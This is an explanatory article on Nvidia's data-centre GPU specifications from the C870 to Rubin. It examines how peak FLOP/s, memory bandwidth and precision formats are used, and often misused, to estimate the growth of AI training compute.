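# Nvidia GPU specifications as a measure of AI compute growth, and the limits of product lists

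## GPU specifications and training compute

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel. Engineers built the first GPUs to draw images for games. The same design suits artificial intelligence, because training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, most of which can run in parallel. Data-centre GPUs, which go into servers rather than gaming or office computers, are now the main hardware for AI, and the American company Nvidia is their leading maker.

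Nvidia publishes the maximum operations per second, memory capacity, and power draw of each of its chips. Forecasters often start with these specifications when estimating how fast AI computing power is growing. They plot operations per second against launch date and measure the slope. Many have copied the numbers from Wikipedia's list of Nvidia GPUs or from similar tables. The method is easy to carry out and repeat, but it depends on several assumptions that can't be checked from the table alone.

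### What a GPU does during training

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds up the results. In the simplest kind of layer, as Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* explains, the weights form one matrix and the inputs form another, so running the layer means multiplying two matrices. If the first has M rows and K columns and the second has K rows and N columns, the product has M × N entries, and each entry is a sum of K products. Computing it therefore takes M × N × K multiply-adds. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition, so the total is 2 × M × N × K. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion operations.

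Training repeats matrix multiplications, first to produce a prediction and then to work out how each weight should change. Other steps, such as rescaling the numbers between layers, add little computation. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of 99.8% for matrix multiplication's share of the operations in a layer of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

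A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large or small values. FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures the speed of a chip. One TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s. Many documents, including Nvidia's own guides, write "FLOPS" for both FLOP and FLOP/s.

Precision is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Using fewer bits makes rounding coarser but saves memory and increases speed. On recent Nvidia chips, halving the bits roughly doubles the peak rate. BF16, another 16-bit format common in training, runs at the same speed as FP16.

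A GPU does its arithmetic in streaming multiprocessors (SMs), blocks that repeat across the chip. The H100, often used as a reference in forecasting, has 132 SMs in its SXM version, the module that mounts on a server board. Each SM has 128 CUDA cores and 4 Tensor Cores (Nvidia, 2022). A CUDA core is a general-purpose unit that does one multiply-add, or two operations, per tick of the chip's clock, so the 128 together do 256 FP32 operations per tick. A Tensor Core only multiplies two small matrices and adds the result to a third. The first generation, in 2017, worked on 4 × 4 matrices and did 64 multiply-adds per tick, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. Each Tensor Core in the H100 does 512, so the four in an SM do 4,096 FP16 operations per tick, sixteen times what the CUDA cores do in FP32. Nearly all of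 the arithmetic in AI training runs on the Tensor Cores.

GPU memory is specified by its capacity and bandwidth. Capacity is how many bytes the memory can hold, which limits how much of a model fits on one GPU. Bandwidth is how many bytes per second can move between the memory and the processor. Nvidia lists 80 GB of memory and 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth in the H100 SXM data sheet. Data-centre GPUs reach such bandwidths with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor.

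Bandwidth matters because a fast processor can run out of data to work on. To test for this, Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* divides a chip's peak rate by its bandwidth and compares the result with the number of operations a task does for each byte it moves. The threshold is about 139 operations per byte for the V100, Nvidia's data-centre chip of 2017, and about 295 for the H100. One of the guide's examples, a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs that handles 512 examples at once, does 315 operations per byte, so arithmetic rather than bandwidth limits its speed on both chips, though only by a small margin on the H100. With one example at a time, the layer does about 1 operation per byte, and most of the Tensor Cores' capacity sits idle on either chip. Training uses large batches, so forecasters look at FLOP/s first and at bandwidth second, if at all.

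### How a peak figure is computed

The headline number in a specification is peak performance, the highest rate the chip could reach in theory. It comes from multiplication:

Peak FLOP/s = number of SMs × operations per clock tick per SM × clock rate

For FP16 on the H100 SXM, Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, calculate 132 × 4,096 × 1.83 GHz = 989.4 TFLOP/s, which matches the published 989. The same calculation works for other chips. In *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a contributor checked three of them in reverse, dividing the published peak by the operations per clock cycle, and got a plausible clock rate each time.

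| GPU | SMs | FP16 operations per tick per SM | Clock (GHz) | Peak (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 PCIe | 80 | 1,024 | 1.367 | 112 |
| A100 | 108 | 2,048 | 1.410 | 312 |
| H100 PCIe | 114 | 4,096 | 1.620 | 756 |
| H100 SXM | 132 | 4,096 | 1.830 | 989 |
| GB200 (one GPU) | 148 | 8,192 | 2.062 | 2,500 |

(PCIe versions are cards for a standard server slot.)

The clock rate is the easiest term to get wrong. The H100 SXM has a maximum clock of 1.98 GHz, but its Tensor Cores reach only 1.83 GHz in FP16. Using 1.98 GHz in the formula therefore gives 1,070 TFLOP/s, which is 8% too high. The CUDA cores do run at 1.98 GHz, so their throughput is 132 × 256 × 1.98 GHz, or 67 TFLOP/s, which also matches the data sheet.

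These figures can be obtained without running the chip, and a working chip may never reach them. When Pedersen and colleagues kept an H100 busy with one large matrix multiplication, its power and heat controls limited the clock to an average of 1.352 GHz. At that speed, even fully occupied Tensor Cores would deliver about 730 TFLOP/s, a quarter below the specification.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A single H100 running at its FP16 peak would need about 16,000 years to do that many operations, and 100,000 of them would need about two months. Forecasters care about training compute because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Compute also costs money,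 so a forecast of how large training runs will be in three years is also a forecast of what they will cost and how few companies will be able to pay for them. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, training compute for the leading language models grows about fivefold a year. Developers seldom publish the total for a new model, so outsiders often estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, their peak rate, the share of that peak achieved and the length of the run.

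### Why Nvidia chips became the yardstick

Most AI developers have trained on Nvidia hardware. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT limit their study to Nvidia's data-centre GPUs because these are "by far the most widely used chips for AI workloads". They argue that earlier studies gave too much weight to devices few people use, because they pooled many vendors and product classes. How far to take this criticism is debatable, but a trend line fitted to chips that nobody trains on is of little use to a forecaster.

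Nvidia's GPUs are also convenient to study. The company has sold data-centre GPUs since the 2000s, long enough to fit a trend, and its data sheets list mostly the same few quantities for each product. In the methodology for its chip-sales estimates, Epoch AI notes that companies mostly do not disclose exact sales, but that Nvidia has provided the most informative direct figures for its two recent generations, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Blackwell.

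Nvidia chips have become the unit for measuring other companies' chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, converting each chip by its peak rate in 8-bit operations. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, with perhaps 16 million of them in operation.

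A series built only from Nvidia specifications leaves out a good deal of AI compute, including Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Epoch AI finds that Google held the most AI compute at the end of 2025, mainly because of these chips, which it designs for itself.

### The proxy argument

People who forecast AI compute from a list of GPUs rarely write out their reasoning. They argue roughly that the FLOP/s figures have grown by some factor per year and represent what the chips contribute to training, so AI compute has grown, and will probably keep growing, at a rate that can be read off the list. This argument requires six premises to be true.

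Peak GPU specifications can overstate training compute and still give the correct growth rate, as long as they overstate it by the same factor over time. This would be the case if every run achieved exactly 30% of peak. If the factor changes over time, the estimated growth rate will be wrong. Estimating the compute of a single training run requires the absolute figure to be right, so even a constant error matters.

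1. The listed figure measures useful arithmetic. For one H100 SXM, Nvidia lists 67 TFLOP/s in FP32 and 1,979 in FP16, the second being a "sparse" figure, double the ordinary 989, that applies only if half the entries in a matrix are zero in a fixed pattern. A forecaster who takes different kinds of figure for different chips measures the switch along with the progress. At the H100's launch Nvidia advertised about six times the peak of the A100, its predecessor, and a factor of two in that came from comparing 8-bit operations on the new chip with 16-bit operations on the old one.

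2. A row in the list is a consistent unit. "H100" is the name of several products. The SXM version peaks at 989 TFLOP/s in FP16 and the PCIe card at 756. A further version, the H100 NVL, reaches 835, according to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026). So "10,000 H100s" can differ by 31% in peak performance without anyone having made a mistake.

3. Training runs achieve a stable share of the figure. Pedersen and colleagues looked at 608 training jobs that one research group ran on H100s in 2025 and found an average of about 25% of peak, with wide variation between jobs. These were not frontier runs, and a low share would do no harm to a growth rate if it stayed put. On that question the evidence is thin: Epoch AI found the share rising by about 1.1 times a year, from only 22 models. Over five years that would compound to a factor of 1.6.

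4. Launch dates and prices are right. A growth rate is a ratio spread over an interval, and the dates supply the interval. From the A100 to the H100 SXM, peak FP16 performance rose 3.2 times. If two years separate the chips, that is 78% a year, but with two and a half years between them it is 59%. Announcement and first shipment can easily lie half a year apart. Prices matter in the same way to anyone who measures FLOP/s per dollar.

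5. The list is accurate. Errors can enter without any carelessness on the part of the person copying. In an early version of the H100 white paper, Nvidia marked the clock rate "Not Finalized" and gave round preliminary peaks: 1,000 TFLOP/s for FP16, where the final figure is 989, and 60 for FP32, where it is 67. A row that someone filled in during the launch week and never revisited would still be 10% too low in the FP32 column. Wikipedia's list is not the only option here, since Epoch AI's *Data on Machine Learning Hardware* (2024) covers GPUs and TPUs in a downloadable table, but every such table is a copy of something.

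6. Growth per chip tells us about growth in total compute. This premise carries the most weight, and it looks doubtful even if the other five hold. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP16 performance doubled every 1.43 years, which is about 1.6 times a year. Epoch AI's dashboard has the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5 times a year, and the training compute of leading language models growing five times. The periods behind these rates do not match exactly, so the comparison is rough. Even so, dividing five by 1.6 leaves a factor of about three per year that has to come from somewhere other than faster FP16 arithmetic on each chip: more chips in each run, longer runs, lower precision, or better use of the hardware.

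## How Nvidia's data-centre GPUs changed from 2007 to 2026

FP16 performance grew by an average of 1.6 times a year, but very unevenly. The peak rose sixfold between Nvidia's leading chips of 2016 and 2017, by only about a third between those of 2013 and 2015, and not at all between those of 2024 and 2025. The increases also had different causes, and some of the largest came from changes that can happen only once, such as the first hardware for FP16.

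The table gives Nvidia's published specifications for leading chips of each generation. The last column divides peak performance by memory bandwidth.

| GPU (generation) | Year | Dense FP16 (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C870 (Tesla) | 2007 | 0.35 (FP32) | 1.5 | 0.077 | 171 | 4.5 |
| M2090 (Fermi) | 2011 | 1.3 (FP32) | 6 | 0.177 | 225 | 7.5 |
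| K40 (Kepler) | 2013 | 5.0 (FP32) | 12 | 0.288 | 235 | 18 |
| M40 (Maxwell) | 2015 | 6.8 (FP32) | 12 | 0.288 | 250 | 24 |
| P100 (Pascal) | 2016 | 21 | 16 | 0.732 | 300 | 29 |
| V100 (Volta) | 2017 | 125 | 16 | 0.900 | 300 | 139 |
| A100 (Ampere) | 2020 | 312 | 80 | 2.04 | 400 | 153 |
| H100 SXM (Hopper) | 2022 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 | 295 |
| H200 (Hopper) | 2024 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 700 | 206 |
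| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 2,250 | 192 | 8 | 1,000 | 281 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 2,250 | 270 | 8 | 1,100 | 281 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 288 | 19.2 | not listed | 208 |

The first four chips had no FP16 hardware, so their rows give the FP32 peak, which Del Sozzo and colleagues also use for that period. The A100 row describes the 80 GB version. The first A100s, released earlier in 2020, had 40 GB of memory and 1.56 TB/s of bandwidth.

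The figures in the Blackwell rows are less certain than the others. Nvidia mostly describes the B200 and B300 through server boards that hold eight of them, so finding the figure for one chip means dividing by eight and sometimes making an inference. The memory sizes in those two rows come from Del Sozzo and colleagues, who note that Nvidia's public documents are less thorough for Blackwell than for its older chips. CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a cloud provider's product page, also lists 192 GB for the B200, with memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s. The GB200 has a higher FP16 peak, 2,500 TFLOP/s, because it puts Blackwell GPUs on a module with an Nvidia CPU and runs them faster.

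### What produced each jump

Each jump splits into the three factors of the peak formula.

| Step | FP16 peak | SMs | Operations per tick per SM | Clock rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C870 to M2090 | × 3.9 | × 1.0 | × 4 | × 0.96 |
| M2090 to K40 | × 3.8 | × 0.94 | × 6 | × 0.67 |
| K40 to M40 | × 1.4 | × 1.6 | × 0.67 | × 1.27 |
| M40 to P100 | × 3.1 | × 2.3 | × 1 | × 1.33 |
| P100 to V100 | × 5.9 | × 1.43 | × 4 | × 1.03 |
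| V100 to A100 | × 2.5 | × 1.35 | × 2 | × 0.92 |
| A100 to H100 | × 3.2 | × 1.22 | × 2 | × 1.30 |
| H100 to B200 | × 2.3 | × 1.12 | × 2 | × 1.01 |
| B200 to Rubin | × 1.8 | × 1.51 | × 1 | × 1.18 |

(The B200 and Rubin clock rates are inferences from the published peaks.)

Until 2006, Nvidia's GPUs had separate units for different drawing steps. That year the company replaced them with identical cores that could do a wider range of arithmetic. The C870 had 128 of these cores, eight to an SM. Over the next eight years Nvidia mainly added cores, reaching 512 in the M2090, 2,880 in the K40 and 3,072 in the M40.

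New manufacturing processes made room for more cores. Each process has a nominal size in nanometres, and a smaller one fits more transistors into the same area. The C870's chip had 681 million transistors at 90 nm, and the K40's had 7.1 billion at 28 nm. Kepler's cores also ran a third slower than Fermi's, which saved power and helped Nvidia fit 192 into each SM instead of 32. Maxwell stayed at 28 nm, with 8 billion transistors, and its peak performance was only 1.4 times Kepler's.

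The P100 moved to 16 nm and almost doubled the transistor count. It was also Nvidia's first data-centre GPU with FP16 hardware. Its CUDA cores could do two FP16 operations in the time of one in FP32, where earlier chips could only imitate 16-bit arithmetic in software. Of the 3.1-fold rise over the M40, the new format accounts for a factor of 2 and everything else for 1.55. (The format doesn't show in the table's column of operations per SM because Nvidia halved the number of CUDA cores in each SM at the same time.)

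The V100 introduced Tensor Cores in 2017 and made the largest jump in the series. Its FP16 peak rose 5.9-fold, while its FP32 peak rose by only about half, from 10.6 to 15.7 TFLOP/s, and its power stayed at 300 W. The gain came from reducing the overhead of each operation. A CUDA core needs three input numbers and its share of an instruction for each multiply-add. A first-generation Tensor Core took in three 4 × 4 matrices, 48 numbers in all, and did 64 multiply-adds with them, which left more of the chip's area and energy for arithmetic.

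Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports that FP16 on Tensor Cores is on average about eight times as fast as FP32 on the same chip. At the rate FP32 was improving in that dataset, a gain of that size would take about seven years. Any trend line that runs through 2017 spreads this jump over the whole period.

Nvidia doubled the FP16 operations per SM again with the A100 and once more with the H100. The A100, made on a 7 nm process, has 54 billion transistors in roughly the same area as the V100's 21 billion. The H100 has 80 billion.

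By then the chips had stopped getting larger. Chipmaking machines project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer one field at a time, and a chip normally can't be larger than that field, which measures about 858 mm². Chip area rose from 610 mm² in the P100 to 815 mm² in the V100, then stayed about the same in the A100 (826 mm²) and H100 (814 mm²).

Chips this size nearly always contain defects, so Nvidia designs them with spare cores. The full H100 design has 18,432 CUDA cores. As Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, the products on sale have 16,896 or 14,592, because Nvidia can switch off defective parts and still sell the chip. This is also why those products have 132 or 114 SMs instead of the full 144.

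Blackwell avoided the limit on chip size by joining two chips, or dies, in one package with a fast link, so that software can treat them as one GPU. The B200 has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H100. The two GPUs use similar manufacturing processes, so most of the increase came from using twice as much silicon. The B200's peak FP16 performance per die is about 1,125 TFLOP/s, only 14% above the H100's. The measured growth rate therefore depends heavily on whether dies or packages are compared.

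The B300 has the same peak FP16 throughput as the B200, but it has more memory and faster FP4, at 14,000 TFLOP/s compared with about 10,000. A forecaster who tracks only FP16 would record no progress for 2025.

Part of these gains came from using more power. Specifications usually give thermal design power, the heat that the cooling system must be able to remove under heavy load. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, it doubles about every 15 years, but 60 of their 102 chips lie between 200 and 300 W because a card in a standard server slot can't draw much more than 300 W. Among the leading chips of each year, power doubles every 8.5 years, and most of the rise is recent. The H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100, but its power rating is 1.75 times as high, so its speed per watt is 1.8 times as high.

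The same caution about 2017 applies to efficiency. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit a growth rate of 55% a year in FP16 performance per watt for the leading chips. From the V100 to the B200, after Tensor Cores arrived, it grew 27% a year, based on the figures in the table. A rate nearer the lower figure is probably a better starting point for estimating how much computing a future data centre will get from a fixed power supply.

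### From GDDR to HBM

Until 2016, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs used GDDR, the type of memory used in gaming cards. GDDR chips sit on the circuit board around the processor, and each has a narrow connection to it. The M40's connection was 384 bits wide in total and carried 6 gigabits per second on each wire, giving a bandwidth of 288 GB/s. Increasing the bandwidth would have required more wires across the board or a higher speed on each, and both would have needed more space and power.

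HBM gets its bandwidth from using many data wires at once. The stacks sit beside the processor on a base with very fine wiring, which leaves room for many more connections. The P100 had four stacks with 1,024 data wires each, for a total of 4,096. Each wire carried 1.43 gigabits per second, about a quarter of the M40's rate per wire, but together they carried 732 GB/s.

Memory capacity didn't rise with bandwidth, because a wider connection doesn't change the number of layers in a stack or the density of each. The P100's stacks held 4 GB each, so the chip had 16 GB. Nvidia's M10, a GDDR board from the same year, had 32 GB. Del Sozzo and colleagues use this pair to show the trade-off, since the P100 had half the M10's memory but more than twice its bandwidth. The bandwidth gap per processor was even larger, because the M10's 333 GB/s is the total for four small processors, each with its own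 8 GB.

HBM capacity then grew because manufacturers made each layer denser and put more layers into each stack, and Nvidia put more stacks around the processor. The H100 uses five stacks of 16 GB and the B200 uses eight stacks of 24 GB. The stacks have to sit along the chip's edge, and two dies side by side have a longer edge than one, so the move to two dies allowed more memory as well as more arithmetic. The B300 has eight stacks of 36 GB, or 288 GB in all. The table lists 270 GB, the amount Del Sozzo and colleagues derive from Nvidia's eight-GPU board.

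Over the whole period, they find that memory size doubles about every 3.3 years and bandwidth every 3.4 across all 102 chips, including modest cards for general server use. For the leading chip of each year, both double about every 2.7 years. In the table, bandwidth rose 104-fold in the 18 years from the C870 to the B300, which is also a doubling every 2.7 years.

HBM has grown by 32% a year in size and 27% in bandwidth, both about 14 percentage points faster than GDDR. Chips with HBM cost much more, so this advantage largely disappears per dollar. Bandwidth per dollar grew by between 5% and 8% a year, whichever type of memory is counted.

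Epoch AI's 2023 study found slower growth, with memory size and bandwidth each doubling about every four years. It covered 47 AI chips from several makers, released between 2010 and 2023, so it ended before the H200 and Blackwell raised capacity from 80 GB to between 141 and 288 GB. Its uncertainty ranges were wide, at three to six years for size and three to five for bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues' rates lie inside these ranges, so the two studies don't really conflict. The newer rates are better for forecasting because they include the recent chips.

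### Rubin

Rubin is the current generation. Nvidia presented the final product line in January 2026 and sells the GPU mainly in the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia announced in its results of 17 November 2026 that the rack had shipped. The platform generated $20 billion in revenue in that first quarter, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

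Nvidia's product page lists one Rubin GPU at 4,000 TFLOP/s in dense FP16, 17,500 in FP8 and 35,000 in FP4. Going from 16 bits to 8 therefore gives more than four times the speed, compared with about twice on earlier chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts Rubin at about 1.6 times the speed of the GB200 in FP16 and 3.5 times in FP8 and FP4.

Rubin has 224 SMs and 28,672 CUDA cores, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores*. If each SM still does 8,192 FP16 operations per clock cycle, as in Blackwell, the published FP16 peak implies a clock of 2.18 GHz. Doubling that number would imply a clock of 1.09 GHz, which is implausibly low, especially as the FP32 peak of 130 TFLOP/s implies 2.27 GHz. So it looks as if Nvidia left the FP16 part of the Tensor Cores unchanged for the first time since 2017 and used the new transistors for lower precision and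 more SMs. Rubin has 336 billion transistors in total, according to Mujtaba (2026), *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*.

Memory capacity is 288 GB, the same as in the B300's eight stacks, but bandwidth is higher. In January, Tom's Hardware reported 22 TB/s from eight stacks of HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory. HBM4 doubles the wires per stack to 2,048, and reaching 22 TB/s over eight stacks requires about 10.7 gigabits per second on each wire, compared with 8 in the industry standard. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia had asked memory makers to go well beyond the standard to match a coming AMD chip. SemiAnalysis expected the first shipments to deliver closer to 20 TB/s.

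At the end of October 2026, Nvidia cut the published memory bandwidth of the rack version of Rubin to 19.2 TB/s per GPU. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, describes the edit as quiet. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian report, compares the old and new tables. The speed of the link between GPUs fell from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, while the arithmetic figures stayed the same. The cuts were larger for a smaller system with eight Rubin GPUs, whose total memory bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 TB/s and memory from 2.3 to 2 TB. Each of its GPUs has about 16 TB/s and 250 GB, so "Rubin" already covers two rather different memory specifications. Any table filled in between January and October and not updated since overstates memory bandwidth by 15% for the rack version and 35% for the eight-GPU system.

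Nvidia's specification table for Rubin gives no per-GPU power rating. Tom's Hardware reported that it had risen by 500 W to 2,300 W, which would be about twice the B300's. Nvidia's own page describes a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2,500 W per GPU including its share of the CPUs, networking and cooling. If each GPU drew 2,300 W, only 200 W would be left for the rest, so Nvidia presumably plans for GPUs at such a site to draw less than the reported maximum. Until Nvidia publishes a rating, it isn't possible to say how much of Rubin's gain over Blackwell comes from efficiency.

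### Why FP64 fell after Hopper

FP64 uses 64 bits per number, and scientists need it for simulations such as climate models, where rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Peak FP64 speed fell from 67 TFLOP/s on the H100's Tensor Cores to about 40 on the B200 and just over 1 on the B300. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that AMD's leading chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as the B300 in this format.

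The cause is that FP64 units compete with Tensor Cores for space on the chip. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. FP64 has 53 significant binary digits and FP16 has 11, so an FP64 multiplier takes up roughly twenty times the area of an FP16 one. AI training has almost no use for the extra digits. Del Sozzo and colleagues think Nvidia gave up FP64 units in the B300 to make room for more Tensor Core capacity.

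FP64 performance had also fallen before, from 1.7 TFLOP/s in the K40 to 0.2 in the M40, but it then rose to 5.3 in the P100. The drop after Hopper may also be temporary. Rubin is back at 33 TFLOP/s, about what the H100's CUDA cores deliver and half the H100's Tensor Core peak. Nvidia now advertises the Rubin platform to supercomputing centres for its "native double-precision (FP64) performance", in an announcement carried in *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science* (Davison, 2026).

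An earlier version of the Rubin table, which Wccftech reproduced, also lists 200 TFLOP/s for FP64 matrix multiplication. This figure is for emulated FP64, in which software splits each number into shorter pieces, multiplies the pieces on the Tensor Cores and adds up the results. It is about three times the H100's 67 TFLOP/s, but Rubin's native FP64 figure is lower than the H100's.

Nvidia has since announced a separate chip for science, Rubin HPC, with more than 50,000 CUDA cores. *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation* (Peddie, 2026) gives its expected availability as 2028 and notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed its FP64 performance. If Nvidia does split its product line between science and AI, FP64 performance will be an even poorer guide to the chips that AI developers buy.

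### Arithmetic against bandwidth

Over most of the period, arithmetic speed grew much faster than memory bandwidth. The C870 could do 4.5 operations for each byte it moved to or from memory, and the H100 can do 295. Engineers call this growing gap the memory wall.

The B300's 2,250 TFLOP/s and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth give a ratio of 281 operations per byte, close to the H100's and about twice the V100's 139. Even with good software, a task that does fewer operations per byte than its chip's ratio can't use the chip's full arithmetic speed.

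Generating text is such a task. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. For each token, the GPU has to read all the weights the model uses from memory. If a model has 7 billion weights and uses all of them for every token, then in FP16, where each weight takes 2 bytes, the GPU reads 14 GB per token. Each weight is used in one multiply-add, which counts as two operations, so the GPU performs 14 billion operations per token. This is one operation per byte, far below the ratio of any chip in the table.

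| GPU | Tokens per second that bandwidth allows | Tokens per second that arithmetic allows |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 64 | 8,900 |
| H100 | 239 | 71,000 |
| B300 | 571 | 161,000 |

Memory bandwidth limits the speed of text generation, and the Tensor Cores are idle more than 99% of the time. From the V100 to the H100, peak FP16 performance rose 7.9-fold, but text generation sped up only 3.7-fold. A forecast based on FP16 performance would have overestimated the speedup by a factor of about two.

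Companies that run such models partly solve this problem by serving many users at once. The GPU reads the weights once and uses them for one token in each conversation, so with 100 conversations it does about 100 operations per byte. By this estimate, an H100 needs 295 simultaneous conversations to keep its Tensor Cores busy, and a B300 needs 281.

Memory capacity is often the first limit on how many conversations a GPU can handle at once. Besides the model's weights, the GPU stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in each conversation, known as the key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them. In a model with the dimensions of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 2.1 GB for a conversation of 4,096 tokens. An H100 has 66 GB left after loading the weights, enough for about 30 such conversations. A B300 has room for about 120.

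The GPU must also reread each cache for every new token, and these reads can't be shared between conversations. With 30 full conversations, an H100 reads about 78 GB to produce 30 tokens. This limits it to at most about 1,300 tokens per second, under 2% of what its arithmetic speed would allow. Newer models have smaller caches, which reduces the reading considerably, but long conversations and documents increase it again.

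The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so comparing their peak FP16 speeds shows no progress. But the H200 has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB, and memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s instead of 3.35 TB/s. As a result, it can generate text 43% faster for a single conversation, and it can barely hold a 70-billion-weight model in FP16 that would need two H100s.

When a model doesn't fit on one GPU, developers must split it over several, and the parts have to exchange results at every step. That makes the links between chips a third bottleneck. Epoch AI found that the standard server connection grew only from 32 GB/s in 2011 to 128 GB/s in 2023. Nvidia's own NVLink reached 900 GB/s on the H100 and is now at 3 TB/s on Rubin.

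Training is less limited by memory bandwidth because it uses large batches. The FP16 column is still the better guide to training performance, while the bandwidth column is often the better guide for text generation. A forecast of AI compute that covers both needs an assumption about how developers divide their chips between them.

In the table, FP16 operations per byte have not risen since 2022. From the H100 to Rubin, the FP16 peak grew 4.0 times and memory bandwidth 5.7 times, so the ratio fell from 295 to 208. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated from older data that this ratio grew about 30% a year, but it would be a mistake to extend that memory-wall trend forward.

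At lower precision, arithmetic speed is still growing faster than memory bandwidth. An FP8 weight takes one byte instead of FP16's two, so each conversation does two operations per byte read instead of one. The H100 needs about 295 simultaneous conversations to reach its arithmetic limit in either format. Rubin needs fewer in FP16 (208) but more in FP8 (456).

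## What a peak performance figure measures

A peak figure depends on several conditions, including the choice between FP16 and FP8. The H100 SXM has official peaks of 34 and 3,958 TFLOP/s, both correct under different conditions. The table gives Nvidia's figures for the H100 SXM and the B200, in TFLOP/s.

| Format and unit | H100 dense | H100 sparse | B200 dense | B200 sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
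| FP64, CUDA cores | 34 | – | 37 | – |
| FP64, Tensor Cores | 67 | – | 37 | – |
| FP32, CUDA cores | 67 | – | 75 | – |
| TF32, Tensor Cores | 495 | 989 | 1,125 | 2,250 |
| FP16 or BF16, Tensor Cores | 989 | 1,979 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| FP8, Tensor Cores | 1,979 | 3,958 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| INT8, Tensor Cores | 1,979 | 3,958 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| FP4, Tensor Cores | – | – | 9,000 | 18,000 |

(TF32 is a shortened FP32 with the same range but fewer digits. INT8 uses 8-bit whole numbers, so its rates count integer operations.)

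The highest peak performance figure is 116 times the lowest for the H100 and 486 times the lowest for the B200. In most Tensor Core rows, Nvidia's H100 page gives only the larger of two figures, marked with an asterisk. The asterisk means "with sparsity", as Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page explains, and the dense figure is half as large. The B200 figures are Nvidia's specifications for an eight-GPU board, divided by eight.

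### Precision and processing unit

A GPU can process the same number format on different units, each with its own peak speed. Nvidia's preliminary table at the H100's launch listed FP16 performance as 120 TFLOP/s on the CUDA cores and 1,000 TFLOP/s on the Tensor Cores. A database with a single FP16 column could hold either number.

Halving the bits usually doubles the rate. Tirumala and Wong (2024), in slides for Nvidia, list 4,096 multiply-adds per clock tick for a Blackwell SM in FP16, 8,192 in FP8 and 16,384 in FP4. (They print the sparse FP4 rate as 32,786, where doubling gives 32,768, so even a manufacturer's table needs checking.)

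The rule has exceptions, and INT8 is the largest. The B300's dense INT8 peak is about 190 trillion operations per second, a twenty-fourth of the B200's, although the two chips have the same FP8 peak. Converting a B300 into H100 equivalents by its 8-bit rate therefore gives 2.3 H100s using FP8 but a tenth of one using INT8.

Data sheets often leave out the precision a chip uses to add up the results of its multiplications. A matrix multiplication adds thousands of these results into a running total, which may need more bits than the inputs. In FP16, for example, the numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again, and a running total of 8,192 ones would stop there. The H100 can multiply FP8 numbers and keep the total in either FP16 or FP32. Nvidia's gaming cards do FP16 multiplication at half speed when they keep the total in FP32, so their higher listed figure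 doesn't apply to most training.

Nvidia lists an emulated peak for Rubin in FP32 as well as in FP64. The FP32 figure is 400 TFLOP/s for matrix multiplication, compared with 130 for native FP32. Software can emulate FP32 by representing each FP32 number as three BF16 numbers. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) reports that on a GB200 this method took less than half the time of native FP32 and was about 40% more energy-efficient for large matrices. But a trend line from the H100's 67 TFLOP/s to Rubin's 400 would compare native hardware performance with software emulation.

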